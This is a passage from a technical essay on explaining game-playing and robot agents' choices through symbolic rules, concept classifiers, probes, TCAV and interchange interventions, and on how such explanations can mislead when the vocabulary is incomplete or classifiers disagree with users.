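If the robot holds the key in a fifth of all states but in every state where the door opens, coincidence soon becomes unlikely. But almost every state has no skull on the left, so finding none there when the character walks left provides almost no evidence. For a condition that holds with a frequency of 0.9995, it would take about 5,900 successes to reach a confidence of 0.95.

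The calculation for costs has the same form. Let $r$ be the current probability that an action costs at least $k$ whenever a certain concept is true, and let $p_k$ be the share of all sampled uses of the action that cost at least $k$. After a sample in which the concept is true and the cost is at least $k$, the probability of the rule becomes

$$r' = \frac{r}{r + p_k(1-r)}$$

This formula compares the rule with only one alternative, that the concept has no effect on the cost. It leaves out the possibility that the rule is nearly true but has rare exceptions. Suppose a fifth of all attacks cost at least 500, and five sampled attacks with a skull on the left all do. Starting from even odds, the formula gives a confidence of 0.9997 that attacking with a skull on the left always costs at least 500. But suppose the real rule has an exception for a sword, which the character holds in one of every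 hundred such attacks. Five samples would include no sword 95% of the time, so they barely distinguish "always" from "except with a sword". If these were the only two possibilities and started out equally likely, the confidence in "always" would be 0.51.

### Mistakes by the concept classifier

So far, the precondition formula assumes that the system knows which concepts are true. If the classifiers can be wrong, the system has to account for the chance of error.

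Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time, whether the concept is present or absent, and the concept's frequency is 0.2. The action succeeds, but the classifier reports the concept as absent. If the concept is a precondition, this must be a mistake, with probability 0.01. If it isn't a precondition, the probability of the report is

$$0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.99 = 0.794$$

The odds against the concept rise by a factor of 79, so a confidence of 0.5 falls to 0.012, just above the search's cut-off of 0.01. A correct concept can therefore remain in the search after one misreading, and three further successes in which the classifier detects it raise the confidence to 0.58.

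For a concept with a frequency of 0.9995, the same report lowers the confidence only from 0.50 to 0.49, because the concept is so rarely absent that the classifier has probably made a mistake. An imperfect classifier therefore makes a concept that is almost always true slow to rule out as well as slow to confirm.

Sreedharan and colleagues took the error rates for their experiments from each classifier's test data. They acknowledge that the correction depends on these rates being accurate. It also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a classifier misreads every picture of one corner of the screen, it will repeat the mistake each time a random walk passes through that corner, and the system will count each repeat as new evidence. Sreedharan and colleagues explain in their book that cost rules are easier to protect because the system can deliberately understate the costs it observes. This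 keeps the bound safe, although the explanation may need more concepts.

### The reported confidences

The search found the expected rule for every foil, but the confidences varied widely. For the three foils on the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's appendix gives a mean confidence of 0.5044, while the main text gives 0.511 as the lowest value for any foil. These figures must come from different calculations, because a mean can't be below the lowest value. Both are close to even odds. The foil on screen 4 reached 0.8604. The cost rules in Sokoban averaged 0.9996 in the game with the switch and 0.998 in the game with pink cells.

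The low values follow from the formula. Sreedharan and colleagues report frequencies between 0.0005 and 0.206 for their Montezuma concepts, so the negations had frequencies between about 0.79 and 0.9995. On the first screen, the correct answers were all negations, such as not being on the rope.

A confidence of 0.51 is also based on only some of the evidence. If the vocabulary is complete, the last candidate left in the search must be a precondition, however common it is. The formula treats each concept separately, so it doesn't account for this. In such a case, the uncertainty is mostly about whether the vocabulary is missing the relevant concept, and the formula has no term for that.

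Sreedharan and colleagues checked the formula's assumptions in Sokoban, using ten thousand sampling episodes to estimate the frequencies. In the game with the switch, they compared how often each concept was true in states where an action was possible with how often it was true in all states. The largest gap was 0.018, and the average gap for each action was below 0.005. For costs, they compared the share of expensive pushes when a concept was true with the share overall. The largest gap was about 0.11, with averages below 0.05.

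How much these small gaps matter depends on the concept. If a concept is true in 98.15% of all states but the system uses 99.95%, a difference of 0.018, the confidence after 100 successes is 0.51 instead of 0.87. The cost check also left out the concepts most likely to be mistaken for the real cause, those related to pink cells. The apparent reason is that they were all highly correlated with standing on a pink cell, which determines the cost.

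For the experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues also assumed that the concepts were independent. They didn't test this assumption, because they could already see that many of the students' concepts were correlated and some described the same thing.

### A rule that fits every sample and still misleads

Suppose that in the room with the locked door, the hook that holds the key is also a light switch. Lifting the key turns the light on, and the robot can't control the light any other way. The questioner's vocabulary includes light-on but not has-key. The questioner asks why the robot didn't go straight to the door, and the system runs this foil. The door doesn't open, and the light is off.

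Light-on is therefore a candidate, and no sample rules it out, because the robot opens the door only with the key and the light is always on by then. If the light is on in a fifth of the sampled states, three successes bring the confidence to 0.992. The system tells the person that the door opens only when the light is on. The person then presses the hook down by hand and sends the robot to the door, but the door stays locked.

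A larger budget would not prevent this. The search drops light-on only after a success with the light off, and no sequence of the robot's actions leads to one. The system doesn't report a missing concept either, because the candidate list never becomes empty. A model with this rule can even meet the definition of a local symbolic approximation. In every state the robot can reach, the light is on exactly when the robot has the key, so the rule correctly predicts whether the door will open and fails only when a person does something the robot can't.

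Adding has-key to the vocabulary helps only if the system accounts for its correlation with light-on. If the system assumes the two concepts are independent, both reach a confidence of 0.992 and it might report either. Sreedharan and colleagues also give a more general formula, in which $p$ is the frequency of a concept given the other concepts observed in the same state. Light-on is true whenever has-key is, so $p$ equals 1 and the confidence in light-on stays at 0.5. The confidence in has-key stays at 0.5 too, and together these values correctly show that the samples can't separate the two concepts. The simplified formula used in the experiments omits this warning, which would often be needed because users' concepts overlap.

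If the system can edit the simulator's states directly, it can settle the matter by putting the key in the robot's hand, turning the light off and trying the door.

### How far "local" reaches

The rule the system learns depends on the region it samples from. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the example of a game where a sword protects the character from skulls. Across the whole game, moving left requires either having a sword or there being no skull on the left. On the first screen, where the character can't get a sword, it requires only that there be no skull on the left. Both rules are correct for their regions, but a viewer who applies the shorter one to a later screen will think some safe moves are fatal.

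To compare a plan with a foil, a local model only needs to cover the states that occur in them. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a correct model of this small region always preserves which of the two is better. But with so few states, many different rules would fit. If the foil fails at the only attempt to walk left, for example, any concept that is false at that point could serve as the missing precondition. Sampling more widely rules out these accidental fits but also brings in exceptions such as the sword. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest choosing the region according to why the person is asking, if the system knows. For example, an explanation for someone who wants to finish the first screen can leave out the sword.

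The region also affects the confidence, because it determines how common each concept is. If walks across the whole level find no skull on the left in 99.95% of states, 100 successes leave the confidence at 0.51. If the walks stay close to the skull and find none on the left in 70% of states, 13 successes are enough for 0.99, even though the rule and the game are the same. A confidence value is hard to interpret without knowing where the samples came from, and comparing values from different samplers can be misleading.

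### When to give the answer

Sreedharan and colleagues have whoever is responsible for the system set a minimum confidence for giving an explanation. They also suggest deriving this threshold from the cost of a wrong answer, including both the mistakes a misinformed user might make and the loss of trust. Suppose a correct explanation is worth $V$, a wrong one costs $L$, and giving none is worth 0. With confidence $c$, explaining is worthwhile on average when $cV > (1-c)L$, or

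$$c > \frac{L}{V+L}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, which might suit someone watching a game. It is 0.99 if a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, as it might for a technician about to reach into a machine.

The calculation only works if the confidences are calibrated, so that about nine in ten rules with a confidence of 0.9 are true. The experiments can't establish this because they found too few rules to estimate an error rate. All the rules they found were correct, including those with confidences near 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would have withheld all four correct explanations in Montezuma's Revenge and let through the misleading one in the light switch example.

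Instead of staying silent when an answer is doubtful, the system could tell the user how uncertain it is, as Sreedharan and Kambhampati mention, or collect better evidence. The formula for preconditions uses only successes, which is why confirming "no skull on the left" takes thousands of samples. The system could instead look for states that have a skull on the left but otherwise match states where walking left worked. Suppose walking left would succeed in half of these if the skull made no difference. Each failure then doubles the odds that the skull matters, and seven failures in a row raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.99.

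## What ties a symbol to what the network represents?

A rule such as "moving left requires no skull on the left" relies on a classifier to detect the skull. The confidence formula allows for random mistakes by this classifier, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier has learned the concept the user has in mind, or whether anything inside the agent's network corresponds to that concept.

### Making a concept classifier

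To make a concept classifier, someone collects states in which the concept is true (positive examples) and states in which it is false (negative examples). A learning program then adjusts the classifier until its answers match most of these labels. Testing it on examples held back from training shows how well it handles new ones. Sreedharan and colleagues made classifiers for three sets of concepts:

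| | Montezuma's Revenge | Sokoban with the switch | Sokoban with pink cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | the researchers | six students | seven students |
| Concepts proposed | 10 per screen | 25 | 38 |
| Concepts kept | 10 per screen | 18 | 32 |
| Positive examples per concept | about 600 | 216 on average | 178 on average |
| Average accuracy | 99.72% | 99.46% | 99.34% |

The researchers labelled these examples with scripts rather than by hand. For Montezuma's Revenge, the scripts read certain bytes of the game's memory to find states where a concept was true. The researchers added twice as many random negative examples, trained the classifiers on 70% of the total and tested them on the rest. For Sokoban, they merged the students' overlapping suggestions, dropped those that described strategies or that they couldn't understand, and wrote a script for each remaining concept.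 The classifiers then learned to reproduce the scripts' labels from pictures of the board.

The accuracies therefore measure agreement with the researchers' scripts. The students wrote the descriptions but didn't supply the labels, and where a description was vague, the script determined its meaning.

A highly accurate classifier can also be wrong most of the time when it detects a rare concept. A third of the Montezuma examples were positive, but in the states sampled from play, the rarest concept was true only 0.05% of the time. Suppose its classifier mislabels 0.28% of states, both where the concept is true and where it is false. In 10,000 states from play, it would find the 5 real cases and raise 28 false alarms, so about 85% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues reduced false alarms on the first screen by accepting a "yes" only when the classifier gave it a probability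 above 0.55.

In Sokoban, every state without the concept served as a negative example. If 200 of 20,000 examples are positive, a classifier that labels every example negative is 99% accurate. An average accuracy above 99% is therefore less impressive than it looks, unless the error rates on positive and negative examples are known separately.

The choice of examples matters too. Suppose all the positive examples of "skull on the left" come from the lowest level of the screen and all the negative ones from higher platforms. A classifier could get every example right by detecting only the lowest level. Held-back examples wouldn't expose this, because they would have the same flaw.

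### True, readable or used

Sreedharan and colleagues allow a concept classifier to take either the state or the network's activations as its input. In their experiments, the input was the state, given as the game's memory or a picture of the board. Such a classifier detects what is true in the scene. It would give the same answers for a completely different agent, so its answers are not evidence of what the agent's network represents.

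A *probe* is a classifier that takes activations as its input. To train one, a researcher runs the network on each example, records the activations in one layer and uses them in place of the picture. If the probe can recognise skulls in new states, the layer contains enough information to tell whether a skull is there. However, the later layers might not use that information.

Suppose the agent that jumps at a certain spot out of habit has a network layer with two units. The activation $a_1$ is 1 when the character is at that spot, $a_2$ is 1 when a skull is on the left, and the network's score for jumping is $3a_1 + 0a_2$. A probe can detect the skull perfectly from $a_2$, even though the skull adds nothing to the score.

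Probes can find concepts even in networks that have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They cite reports that probes and other common methods produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were still random. This can happen because random layers can scramble an image without destroying the information in it, and a probe can learn to unscramble it. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's results on a trained network with the same probe's results on an untrained copy.

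Rules can also be built from probes, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) did in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*. They trained probes on an image classifier, using 150 pictures of each concept and 150 without it, then measured how well logical rules over these concepts fitted the network's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule that every striped, horse-like animal counts as a zebra scored 0.98 across 3,000 images. This rule describes the network more directly than a rule about the scene would, since both its concepts come from the network's own activations. But the score would be just as high if the network recognised zebras by their manes, as long as the striped, horse-like animals in the pictures had those manes.

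### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues also measure how the output responds when the activations change. They train a probe that separates the positive from the negative examples with a flat boundary in activation space. The *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the positive examples. Moving the activations in this direction makes them look more like those of a state where the concept is true.

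They then calculate how a tiny step in this direction would change one of the network's outputs:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into the output, and $v$ is the CAV. The gradient $\nabla h$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. The result is a *directional derivative*, the rate of change along one chosen direction.

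For example, suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for "skull on the left" is (0.6, 0.8). In one state, the gradient of the score for jumping is (0.5, −0.1), so $S = 0.30 - 0.08 = 0.22$, and a small step in the CAV's direction would raise the score. In another state, the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1), so $S = -0.04$, and the same step would lower the score slightly.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how often the derivative $S$ is positive. Kim and colleagues developed it for image classifiers, where the score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which $S$ is positive. For a game, one could compute the score over the states in which the agent jumped. If $S$ is positive in 80 of 100 such states, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of the derivative, so it doesn't distinguish a strong influence from a weak one.

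Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with the same positive examples and new random negative examples each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing several hypotheses. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, describes a version that uses at least ten random sets and compares the scores with those of CAVs whose "concept" is itself a random set. This is better than comparing with 0.5, because almost any direction gets a score near 0 or 1 if the gradient is nearly the same in every state.

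The number of negative examples also matters. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild assumptions the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random negative examples. The TCAV score doesn't always become steadier in the same way, because in states where the derivative is close to zero, a slight change in the CAV can flip the derivative's sign. They recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable score, and using more examples per run to get a stable direction. A symbolic model that uses the probe as its concept classifier needs a stable direction, and therefore more examples per run.

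There is some evidence that TCAV can detect what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a caption printed at the bottom, such as a cab with the word "cab". By varying how often the captions were wrong, they got some networks to rely on the picture and others on the caption. They confirmed what each network relied on by testing it with the picture or the caption alone, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that people shown saliency maps of two such networks identified what each relied on only 52% of the time, while people shown TCAV scores were almost always right.

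Many concepts overlap, which makes them harder to separate than the picture and the caption. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. Suppose the CAVs for "skull on the left" and "on the lowest level" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, because skulls appear mostly on the lowest level. If the score for jumping depends only on the level, its gradient points along the second CAV. The derivative along the skull CAV is then 0.6 in every state, so "skull on the left" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1 even though the network uses only the level.

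A high score also doesn't mean the concept accounts for the whole decision. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe a *completeness score*, which measures how much of the network's accuracy a predictor can recover from a set of concepts alone. If guessing is 50% accurate, the network 90% and the best such predictor 80%, the completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. A low completeness score suggests that the vocabulary is missing something, but a high one only shows that the concepts contain enough information to reproduce the output. The network may still produce it in another way.

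### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the activations that supposedly carry it and checking whether the output changes as the symbolic model predicts. In an *interchange intervention*, they take the new activations from another run of the same network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that for neural networks it may be more natural to insert only values that the network actually produces. An invented value could put the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

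Take a robot whose learned model looks at a camera image and predicts whether an attempt to open the door will succeed. The symbolic model has two variables, at-door and has-key, and says that the door opens only if both are true. A researcher suspects that a certain group of activations carries has-key. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a *base* image, in which the robot is at the door without the key. It predicts that the door stays shut.
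2. Run it on a *source* image, in which the robot is across the room with the key. It again predicts that the door stays shut.
3. Record the suspected has-key activations from the source run.
4. Run the base image again, replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish the calculation.
5. Make the same change in the symbolic model. At-door is still true from the base, and has-key is now true from the source, so the door should open.

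This pair makes a good test because neither image alone leads the network to predict that the door opens. The result depends on what the activations do:

| The swapped activations | Prediction after the swap | Matches the symbolic model? |
|---|---|---|
| carry has-key, and later layers use it | door opens | yes |
| carry has-key, but later layers ignore it | door stays shut | no |
| carry both has-key and at-door | door stays shut | no |

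A probe could read has-key from the activations in all three cases. Only the swap separates them.

The theory behind this test is called *causal abstraction*. Changing the network and then translating the result into concepts should give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the symbolic model. The definition of a local symbolic approximation makes the same kind of comparison, but the change there is an action in the game rather than a change inside the network. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions for neural networks from 2021, and later methods extended them to large language models.

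Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the network and the symbolic model give the same output. This accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The door example has four possible situations, so there are 16 combinations of base and source. If the later layers ignore the swapped activations completely, the outputs still agree in the 12 combinations (75%) where the symbolic model predicts no change, and disagree in the four where it predicts a change. An accuracy of 75% on all pairs would therefore be no evidence that the network uses has-key.

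Researchers often don't know in advance which activations carry a concept. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama calculates with cyclic concepts, describes a common solution. A learning program leaves the network unchanged and searches its activations for a small set of directions along which the swaps produce the outputs the symbolic model predicts. A search with more freedom can more easily find directions that work by accident. Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, so the search needs testing on new pairs and on an untrained network.

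*PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating such activations, points out that even high accuracy on the tested pairs doesn't prove that the symbolic model is an exact abstraction of the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the accuracy depends only on the symbolic model's output, not on its variables or mechanisms. Two symbolic models with different internal rules would get the same score if they predicted the same output after every swap.

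The researcher also has to supply the symbolic model to be tested, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) emphasises. For questions about foils, the search for a missing precondition could supply it. Swapping activations in the agent's learned model would then test whether the model's predictions depend on the concept in the rule, and swapping them in the policy network would test whether the choice of action does. The agent that jumps out of habit would still jump if the "no skull" activations were inserted into its policy network. Sreedharan and colleagues couldn't run this test with their classifiers, which read the game's state and so didn't identify any activations to swap.

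*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a verbal description in a similar way, using the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of what activates a neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. Another model then read the description and estimated how strongly the neuron would have fired at each word. Using these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the repairable damage.

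The description therefore captured much of what the neuron contributed, which is stronger evidence than a matching label. But this result applies to moments when the neuron fires strongly. Descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, a fairly easy test.

### How well do neurons match human concepts?

Grounding would be simple if each human concept had its own neuron, because the system could read the concept from a single number. For years, researchers thought networks were much messier. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, since many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

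Many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a language model's computation in terms of its original neurons can be just as sparse.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable without any such translation. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most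 generous measure.

Better tools and newer models explain part of the difference, and so does the way of counting. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that grew new branches, but someone else could count two or three. He says the percentages depend on such choices and on how weak an activation can be and still count, and he presents them as a rough guide from preliminary audits.

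*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, avoids some of this ambiguity by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", which appears in both answers. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

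The "John" neuron also shows a weakness of concept classifiers. A classifier is trained on examples of when a concept is present, so it can identify what a group of activations responds to without showing what the network uses them for.

Even if every neuron in a network had one clear job, a concept such as "skull on the left" could still be spread over fifty of them, one for skulls, one for objects near the floor and so on. The person asking a question starts from a word and needs to find the matching activations, and the evidence on this is less favourable. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts. The neurons they chose to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained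 on labelled examples. For a user's own concept, collecting examples still seems more reliable than choosing neurons.

The number of neurons involved is also a difficulty. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each word or piece of a word, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. Because the largest model has far more neurons, it still kept about twenty times as many. A complete account of one decision could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it had a clear label.

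Some of a network's processing may also not correspond to any words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of internal representations for concepts that a language model is ready to put into words. By changing these representations, they showed that the model uses them in its reasoning. They describe these representations as a small part of the model's processing, most of which is automatic.

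Most of these findings come from language models, which could pick up human concepts from the human writing they are trained on. An agent that learns a game from rewards has no such source. Its network might represent "skull on the left" or only "places where points are lost", and finding out which would require testing that agent.

### Two meanings of "next to"

The user can still misunderstand the answer when all these tests succeed. In Sokoban, the player can push a box only from a square that shares a side with it. Suppose the script behind the classifier for "next to the box" counts only these four squares, but the user counts all eight surrounding squares, including the four that touch the box only at a corner. The player is on one of these corner squares, and the user asks why it didn't push the box.

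The system finds that pushing requires being next to the box and reports that the player isn't. The rule is true by the script's definition. But a user who can see that the player is next to the box will conclude that the system is wrong or can't detect the box properly, even if the classifier is 100% accurate against the script, the explanatory confidence is 0.99, and an interchange intervention shows that the network uses exactly this concept.

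Overall agreement between the user and the classifier can hide this problem. If the board has 64 open squares with the box in the middle, the player can stand on 63 of them. The user and the classifier disagree about only four, so they agree on 94% of the squares, but those four are half of the squares that the user would call "next to". Those four squares are also the most likely to prompt a question, because people ask when something contradicts their expectations.

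Now suppose the classifier learns from the user's labels and counts all eight squares around the box. "Next to the box" is then true on the corner square, so the search rules it out as the missing precondition. The search can find "in line with the box" instead if the vocabulary includes it. If no other concept fits, no candidates remain and the system reports that it lacks a word. Either result is more useful to the user than a true explanation that they would take to be false.

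Kambhampati and colleagues likewise argue that a grounding should approximate how the end user understands the concept. They expect crowdsourced labels to be good enough for most everyday words, but think specialised fields may need their own examples. They also want systems that can resolve mismatches by talking to the user. "Next to" is an everyday phrase, but what counts as "next to" depends on the game and the person, so general-purpose labels might not be enough.

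Another option is to change the network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried this after their network classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct, brown-striped relative of the zebra, as a zebra. They added a rule that striped, horse-like animals that are not black and white don't count as zebras, and retrained the network for five rounds. The rule's score rose from 0.09 to 0.94, and the quagga's score as a zebra ended at 0.08. Retraining makes sense when the user has the right to decide what belongs in a category. It would be a mistake in Sokoban, because an agent retrained to treat corner squares as "next to" a box still couldn't push the box from them.

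It is easier to check the meaning before giving any explanations. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' user studies, participants learned five concepts and then took a quiz matching new states to them. Such a quiz works only if it includes the doubtful cases. With the box in the middle of the board, five random positions would include no corner square about 72% of the time, and the user would pass with the disagreement unnoticed. A single question about a corner square would reveal it.

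## What happens when the vocabulary lacks the word that is needed?

A quiz can show that a person and a classifier use the same word differently, but it doesn't help when there is no word for what made the foil fail. Suppose the viewer of Montezuma's Revenge has supplied words for ladders, ropes, platforms and the key, but none for skulls, and then asks why the character didn't go left.

### How the system can notice the gap

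Sreedharan and colleagues' search for a missing precondition reports a gap in the vocabulary when it has eliminated every candidate on its list. This report can be wrong if a classifier makes mistakes or if the precondition contains "or". For example, if a door opens with either a key or a crowbar, a success with only the key eliminates the crowbar, and a success with only the crowbar eliminates the key. The list is then empty even though the viewer has both words. The system should therefore try combinations of existing concepts before it asks anyone for a new one. If two states have exactly the same true concepts but the action works in one and fails in the other, no combination can explain the difference, and the vocabulary needs another word unless a classifier is wrong.

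When a foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the vocabulary has a gap if even all its concepts together can't explain the higher cost. For example, in the version of the game where a sword lowers the cost of attacking the skull, explaining why the attack foil costs too much required the concept no-sword. Suppose the vocabulary has no word for the sword, and the samples include an armed character in a state where the same concepts are true. The system can then establish only that the foil costs at least 17. Since the agent's plan costs 20, this doesn't show that the foil is worse, and the search reports a missing concept.

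### When a wrong word fits the samples

Neither alarm goes off unless the samples rule out every wrong answer. A concept that is irrelevant to the action but true in 80% of states will almost certainly be false in at least one of 100 successes. But the most common concepts in Montezuma's Revenge are true in 99.95% of states, and an irrelevant concept that common has a 78% chance of being true in all of 500 successes, in which case the samples don't rule it out.

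Suppose the skull was beside a lamp when the move failed, and the vocabulary includes "not beside the lamp" but nothing about skulls. Random walks seldom pass the lamp, so they probably won't rule this concept out, and the viewer will be told that the character can't walk left beside a lamp. The viewer may well believe it. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias. Someone who already suspects the lamp is the most likely to have added it to the vocabulary.

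Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar mistake in systems that interpret demonstrations and other wordless input from people. Such a system may settle for a hypothesis in the words it has when it really needs a new one. They suggest that it always keep some uncertainty about its hypotheses. In the precondition search, this could mean giving "the right word is missing" a probability of its own. Say this probability starts at 0.2, and ten candidates share the other 0.8 equally. One candidate, with frequency $p$, survives $n$ successes while the other nine drop out. The odds that the survivor is the real precondition are then

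$$\frac{0.08}{0.2\,p^n}$$

A survivor with a frequency of 0.2 reaches a probability of 0.98 after three successes. The lamp, with a frequency of 0.9995, reaches only 0.34 after 500 successes, so a missing word is still more likely, and the system could request one even though the list never became empty. This wouldn't detect the case of the light switch under the robot's key, because "light on" is uncommon and still holds at every success.

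### Asking the person

The simplest remedy is to ask the person for another concept. Sreedharan and colleagues expect that an open request would produce irrelevant suggestions, so they propose giving the person a hint, such as a saliency map. The system would then test each suggestion before using it in an explanation.

One of their user studies gives some reason to doubt that a saliency map is a useful hint. Students played a version of Sokoban in which the player can't push the box until a switch is on, and they received an explanation each time they tried to push it with the switch off. The 23 students who saw the missing precondition in words finished the game in an average of 44 seconds, while the 25 who saw a saliency map took an average of 134 seconds, although every map highlighted the switch. The students weren't trying to name a concept, so the study doesn't directly measure how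 well a map helps with that. A more specific hint would be a pair of states in which the same vocabulary concepts are true but the action works in only one, since the missing concept must differ between them.

Once the person has found the word, the system still needs examples to ground it. If "skull on the left" is true in one state in a hundred, the person would have to label about 10,000 random states to find 100 positive examples.

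### Learning a word from what it leads to

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that reduces this work, PRESCA (Preference Specification through Concept Acquisition). Its purpose is to let people tell an agent what to avoid, but an explanation could also use the concepts it learns. PRESCA looks for examples of a new concept by using a known concept that depends on the new one.

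The test domain is a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft on a 7 by 7 grid, where the agent has to put a ladder at a target. It can make a ladder from planks, or it can fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no such concept. It does know has-broken-ladder. PRESCA then works as follows:

1. The user states the causal relation, which is that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder.
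2. The agent acts at random until has-broken-ladder changes from false to true. The state just before the change is a *seed*, a likely example of in-storage-area. If something else could have caused the change, the user checks the seed.
3. The agent takes short random walks from the seeds, and the user labels the states along the way. Many will be positive, because a concept that is true in one state usually stays true for a few steps.
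4. The user labels random states to provide negative examples. Most will be negative, because most concepts are rarely true.
5. The system trains a classifier on 100 positive and 200 negative examples and adds the concept to the vocabulary, where later users can find it.

If the vocabulary contains only has-ladder, the system first has to learn has-broken-ladder as an intermediate concept. An intermediate concept only has to be accurate enough to produce seeds, so PRESCA can use fewer user labels. The user draws a box around the relevant part of 15 images, and the system labels other images by whether they contain a similar patch. If the resulting classifier produces too few real seeds, PRESCA goes back to asking the user for labels.

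| Known concept | Stepping stones | Labels requested | Boxes drawn | Labels requested without using boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has-broken-ladder | 0 | 303 | 0 | – |
| has-ladder | 1 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| ladder-at-target | 2 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

Soni and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty for entering the storage area. It reached the goal on all ten maps without entering the area. Without the penalty it always went in, because they had added a reward for picking up the broken ladder.

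The first row is close to the minimum, since the settings called for 300 labels. But the user in these tests was a program that answered every question correctly, and a real person would make mistakes. PRESCA also needs a user who knows which concept is missing, and the viewer who asks about going left doesn't. The viewer could use it after thinking of skulls. The states where walking left failed might then serve as seeds, although Soni and colleagues didn't test this.

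### Letting the machine invent the word

A machine could also find the missing concept on its own. Konidaris and colleagues (2018) derived symbols from a robot's skills, and Bonet and Geffner (2019) derived them from how a task's states connect. These symbols support planning, but Kambhampati and colleagues point out that they may not make sense to people.

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, get names by having GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, propose the symbols. Their robot starts with a few skills, such as stacking one object on another, and can observe whether an attempt succeeded. It has no concepts at all. It learns *predicates*, which are concepts with slots for objects, such as "holding the mug" or "holding the plate". SkillWrapper repeats three steps:

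1. **Collect attempts.** GPT-5 proposes sequences of skills. The system favours those that should give a useful mix of successes and failures and those that combine skills in orders the robot has seldom tried. The robot carries out a sequence and records images before and after each skill.
2. **Invent predicates.** The system looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current predicates can't explain. GPT-5 sees the pair and proposes a predicate that distinguishes them. The system keeps the predicate only if rules that include it fit enough of all the attempts so far.
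3. **Learn rules.** The system groups successful attempts by what they changed. The preconditions for each group are the predicates that were true at the start of every attempt in it.

Two formal criteria decide when to invent a predicate. Let $I$ be the set of states where a skill really succeeds and $\Phi$ the set where the current rules predict success. Leaving aside which objects are involved, the criterion for preconditions is that the data contain a success from state $s_i$ and a failure from state $s_j$ with

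$$s_i \in I,\quad s_j \notin I,\quad\text{but both } s_i, s_j \in \Phi$$

In other words, the rules predicted success both times and were wrong once. The criterion for effects uses $\Delta(s,s')$, the predicates that an attempt made true or false. It applies when

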